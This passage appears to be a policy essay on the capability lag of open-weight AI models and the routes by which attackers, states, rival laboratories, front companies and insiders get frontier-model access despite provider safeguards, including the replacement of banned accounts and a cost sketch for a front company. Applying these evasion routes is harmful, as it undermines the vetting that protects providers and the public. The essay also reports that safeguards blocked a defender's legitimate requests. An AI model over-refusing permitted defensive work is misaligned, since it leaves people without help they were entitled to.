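Recent estimates mostly put open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scores as well on Epoch's measure as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Just Security gives an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models since 2023. The analyst firm RedMonk uses the Claude and ChatGPT models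 of November 2025 as its standard for "good enough" and, according to @IT, thinks open-weight models met it by April or July 2026, five to eight months later.

These estimates use different tests and different models, so averaging them is of little use. A lag in months also doesn't show how much worse a model is today. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware).

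If the lag holds, keeping someone away from a frontier model mostly delays them. A software company, for example, can use a half-year delay to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model without refusals. The delay is worth less if the harm would be just as serious half a year later.

Open-weight models may already be good enough for many developers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 "genuinely capable of many of the same coding and agentic tasks" that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Liu, however, evidently still found Claude worth the trouble of replacing banned accounts. Criminals can also use other people's unprotected servers, which mostly run open-weight models. Intezer considers these servers the most durable source for attackers, though usually a less capable one.

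A state service gains more from switching to a model it runs on its own machines, because its questions stay secret. Just Security cites research by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The Chinese military doesn't need an account with an American provider for such work.

Defenders use the same substitutes. Attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026. @IT reports that the company tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Zhipu's GLM instead. Tighter refusals would push more defenders to substitutes unless providers can vet those defenders quickly.

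A rival laboratory has less use for an open-weight model, because it wants answers from a model better than its own. If copied answers help Chinese laboratories build open-weight models, better defences against distillation should make these substitutes lag further behind frontier models. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months. But advanced chips became harder to get at about the same time, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases for that reason, so a longer lag wouldn't by itself show that the defences had worked.

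### Front companies and insiders

A foreign front company gets reliable access by paying full price. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a front costs $20,000 to set up and buys $1,000 of usage a day. If it survives for a year, each dollar of usage costs $1.05, including setup. If the provider exposes it after 30 days, that rises to $1.67. A laboratory or a state could afford either price, but a reseller who competes on price couldn't.

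Such a company pays honestly, so to detect it the provider would need to find out who owns it or notice that its requests don't fit its stated business. Some Chinese companies don't need to hide, since OpenAI and Google have openly supplied those companies' Singapore units.

An insider could be an employee of a vetted customer, a contractor who tests unreleased models, or someone who works for the provider. The thief who attacked about 30 AI companies wanted this kind of access from outside, and Anthropic says he tried more than a dozen ways to get it and failed. An employee with permission wouldn't have to break in. His identity would be genuine, his employer would have passed the vetting, and a few extra questions might look like part of his job.

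An insider at a vetted customer suits a state service that wants a few valuable answers. The insider would be of little use to a laboratory that wants millions of exchanges, because that volume would show up quickly in the records of an organisation with a few dozen approved users. A provider can make this route riskier by recording what vetted customers ask and requiring each person to use a separate login, so that an investigator can trace a suspicious request to one employee.
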